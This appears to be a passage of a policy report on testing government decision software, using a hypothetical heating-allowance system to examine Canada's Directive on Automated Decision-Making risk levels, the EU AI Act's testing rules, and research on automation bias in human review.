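A score of 92 is 54% of the maximum, which puts the software at Level III. If the department also earns at least 62 mitigation points, the score falls to 78.2, or 46%, and the software drops to Level II. Some of those points could come from good privacy practices, which don't make the income predictions more accurate.

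Departments are also told to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the correct one. If eight of the 92 points depend on harms that nobody has studied, the score falls to 84, just under 50%, and the software is again at Level II. A department that looks for problems can therefore end up with stricter requirements than one that doesn't. Departments must complete the questionnaire again before launch and can correct such answers then, but only if they have investigated in the meantime.

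A better way to lower the score would be to reduce the risk itself by changing the design. The software could approve clear cases and send every possible refusal to an officer.

### What each level requires

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows the proposed changes beside the previous text. This table follows that draft of the 2025 amendments.

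| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for accuracy and bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside experts for peer review | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons given with each refusal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who can make the final decision | Software | Software | A person | A person |
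| Who approves use | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of department | Treasury Board |

For the heating allowance, dropping from Level III to Level II would let the software refuse people without an officer making the final decision.

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required departments to test data and models for bias before use. The draft added accuracy and human rights to the required tests, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists accuracy among the tests that apply at every level. *SCITUS* links bias testing to Level III and an independent audit to Level IV, but the official text requires bias tests at every level and lists no independent audit.

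Departments must publish the completed questionnaire before launch, whatever the system's level, and monitor results on a schedule afterwards. The draft also required them to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overrode the software. It extended public notice of automation to Level I systems and required departments to give the Treasury Board's staff a summary of how each system meets the directive.

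The directive does not say how accurate a system has to be. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the directive said that departments had asked what standard they needed to meet and that nobody had developed one. A department could therefore test the heating software, find that it wrongly refuses 10% of eligible applicants, and still launch it if the responsible officials approve.

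### Which faults the tests could find

A wrong rule is the easiest fault to find. The department could run the software on last winter's applications and compare its predictions with what people later earned. Recent retirees would stand out because the software would predict too high an income from their past pay. Departments must also consult lawyers at the concept stage and publish a general explanation of how the system works, so outsiders could spot a faulty rule.

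Feedback loops are harder to find before launch because the software has not yet influenced its own data. Suppose the heating software wrongly refuses 100 people, 80 of them do not appeal, and the department treats those 80 refusals as correct when it retrains the software. The next version will learn from 80 errors. Simulation could reveal the problem before launch, but the directive does not specifically require simulation. After launch, staff could find the problem through monitoring if they checked a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

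Employment and Social Development Canada uses machine learning to find employment insurance claims where a recalculation would change nothing. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this system gives it a risk score of 30 on an older version of the questionnaire, which made it Level I, with no peer review or public notice. Officers recalculate a skipped claim if the client asks about their file. Otherwise, nobody learns whether the software was right to skip it. To find out, the department would need to recalculate a random sample of the skipped claims.

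Rare failures are likely to escape the required tests. If the heating software handles 3,000 test cases without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. With 200,000 applications a year, that would be 200 serious errors. The directive sets no minimum number of test cases.

### Do departments comply?

Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from the public figures. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18 published assessments. Before the government published a register of its AI systems in November 2025, a Treasury Board official told The Canadian Press that there was no "full and complete list" of them (Global News, 2025).

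The register lists 409 systems at 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of the systems, or about 160, were already in production. Comparing the 18 assessments with these 160 systems is unfair, because the count of assessments is older than the register and 86% of the registered systems are for internal use. Many of those only search documents or draft text, so they don't need an assessment.

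Some assessments still appear to be unpublished. The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, wrote that the assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal "and some are". She suggested linking each register entry to its assessment so that anyone could see which were missing.

The register also contains little about testing. In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada committed to a register that covered quality assurance and how departments look for bias. The first version used existing data. Das and colleagues found that many entries mentioned no risks or limitations, and that few described how staff learn to recognise errors. They analysed only what departments had written, so a system may have been tested even if its entry does not mention it. In *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*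 (2025), the government promised public consultations in 2026 to improve the register.

Official reviews have led to some improvements. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* identified problems with peer review and the handling of models. Amendments in 2023 extended the directive to services for the government's own employees and required departments to publish peer reviews before launch. The Treasury Board team that oversees the questionnaire calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024). It has grown from 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the AIA tool* proposed asking whether clients, journalists, auditors or parliamentary committees had already raised problems with the existing service.

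### The EU's duty to test

The EU AI Act has a stricter rule for high-risk AI systems, which include those that decide who gets public benefits or screen job applicants. Under Article 9, developers must test a system before release against measures and probabilistic thresholds they set in advance to suit its purpose. For the heating software, one threshold might be wrongly refusing no more than 2% of eligible applicants in any age group.

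Fixing the measure in advance stops developers from choosing one afterwards that favours their software. Suppose new software is no better than the old process, but has a 5% chance of looking better on any single measure. If the developers can choose among ten independent measures after the test, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one on which the software looks better. The weakness of the EU rule is that developers choose their own thresholds and, for most of the listed uses, assess their own compliance.

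The Act also allows developers to test listed high-risk systems in real conditions before release. They need an approved plan, and participants generally must give informed consent. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last up to six months and be extended once, by up to six more. These rules protect participants better than an ordinary pilot does, but people who consent may differ from those who refuse. If people with complicated finances tend to decline, the heating software will seem more accurate than it is.

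These duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces the amendment.

Before those dates, the Act's bans on certain practices and its rules for general-purpose models still apply. A new ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent takes effect on 2 December 2026. A grace period for marking AI-generated content ends the same day, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act*. Older laws remain in force, including data protection law and the testing rules for trading algorithms. But a public body that starts using benefits software in early 2027 will not yet have to meet the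 Act's testing requirements.

### Does human review catch errors?

Both Canada and the EU rely partly on people to correct the software. Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The EU Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

This bias can be strong even among specialists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

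| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time. An earlier review, *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), covered 74 studies from medicine and other fields. In the studies that Goddard and colleagues could combine, wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If doctors were wrong in 20% of cases without advice, they would be wrong in about 25% with wrong advice.

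Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants; the last group were civil servants. People were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. This suggests that officials don't defer to algorithms more than to human experts, but they may still trust both too much.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a US child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had the caller's account and records about the family, so they could judge a case without the score. An officer who sees only the heating software's predicted income would be much less likely to notice an error.

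Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because a nominal human check makes a faulty system seem acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would review this justification before the agency could go ahead.

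Others have asked what would make oversight effective. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that overseers need the power to intervene, access to relevant information, control over their own behaviour and suitable intentions. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), offers organisations practical help in making human intervention meaningful. These responses are compatible with much of Green's argument, since he would accept human review that an agency had shown to work. It is harder to say what an agency should do before it has that evidence, but for decisions as serious as stopping someone's benefits, Green's answer seems right.

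Agencies could get the evidence fairly cheaply by adding known errors to reviewers' ordinary work and correcting them before anyone is affected. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Counting overrides is less informative, because a 2% override rate could mean that the software is right 98% of the time or that officers are approving nearly everything without looking.

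### Objections to mandatory testing

Testing can be worthwhile even if it delays software that would probably help people. Suppose staff wrongly refuse 4% of 10,000 heating applications a month. New software has an 80% chance of lowering that rate to 2% and a 20% chance of containing a fault that would raise it to 8% for six months before anyone noticed. A month's delay for testing would lead to an average of 160 extra wrong refusals, because there is an 80% chance that the software would have prevented 200. Catching the fault would prevent 2,400 wrong refusals, or 480 on average given the 20% chance that it exists. The delay is therefore worthwhile if the tests would catch more than a third of such faults.

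Testing also costs money, which matters more for a small system than for one that handles thousands of cases a month. Canada partly addresses this by requiring no peer review at Level I. But the level depends on a department's own answers to a questionnaire about its system, so a department that wants to save money has a reason to give low-scoring answers. Publishing the questionnaire lets outsiders challenge those answers if it appears in time.

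Critics also worry that testing will become a formality. Das and colleagues warn that the register could turn accountability into "a performative compliance exercise". Knight Capital's annual review of its trading controls illustrates the danger, since it mostly confirmed that existing controls worked. A required threshold would help, because departments would have to report whether their systems met it. But a threshold can encourage departments to choose easy test cases, so someone outside the project should choose at least some of them.

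The most serious weakness is the reviewer's lack of guaranteed independence, because a department can choose its own peer reviewer, including a company it pays. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also allows reviewers from universities, advocacy groups and labour unions, who may be more willing to criticise. But the department may publish a plain-language summary instead of the full review, which makes it easier to play down criticism. Requiring departments to publish the full review, with only sensitive details removed, would add little work because the reviewer has already written it.
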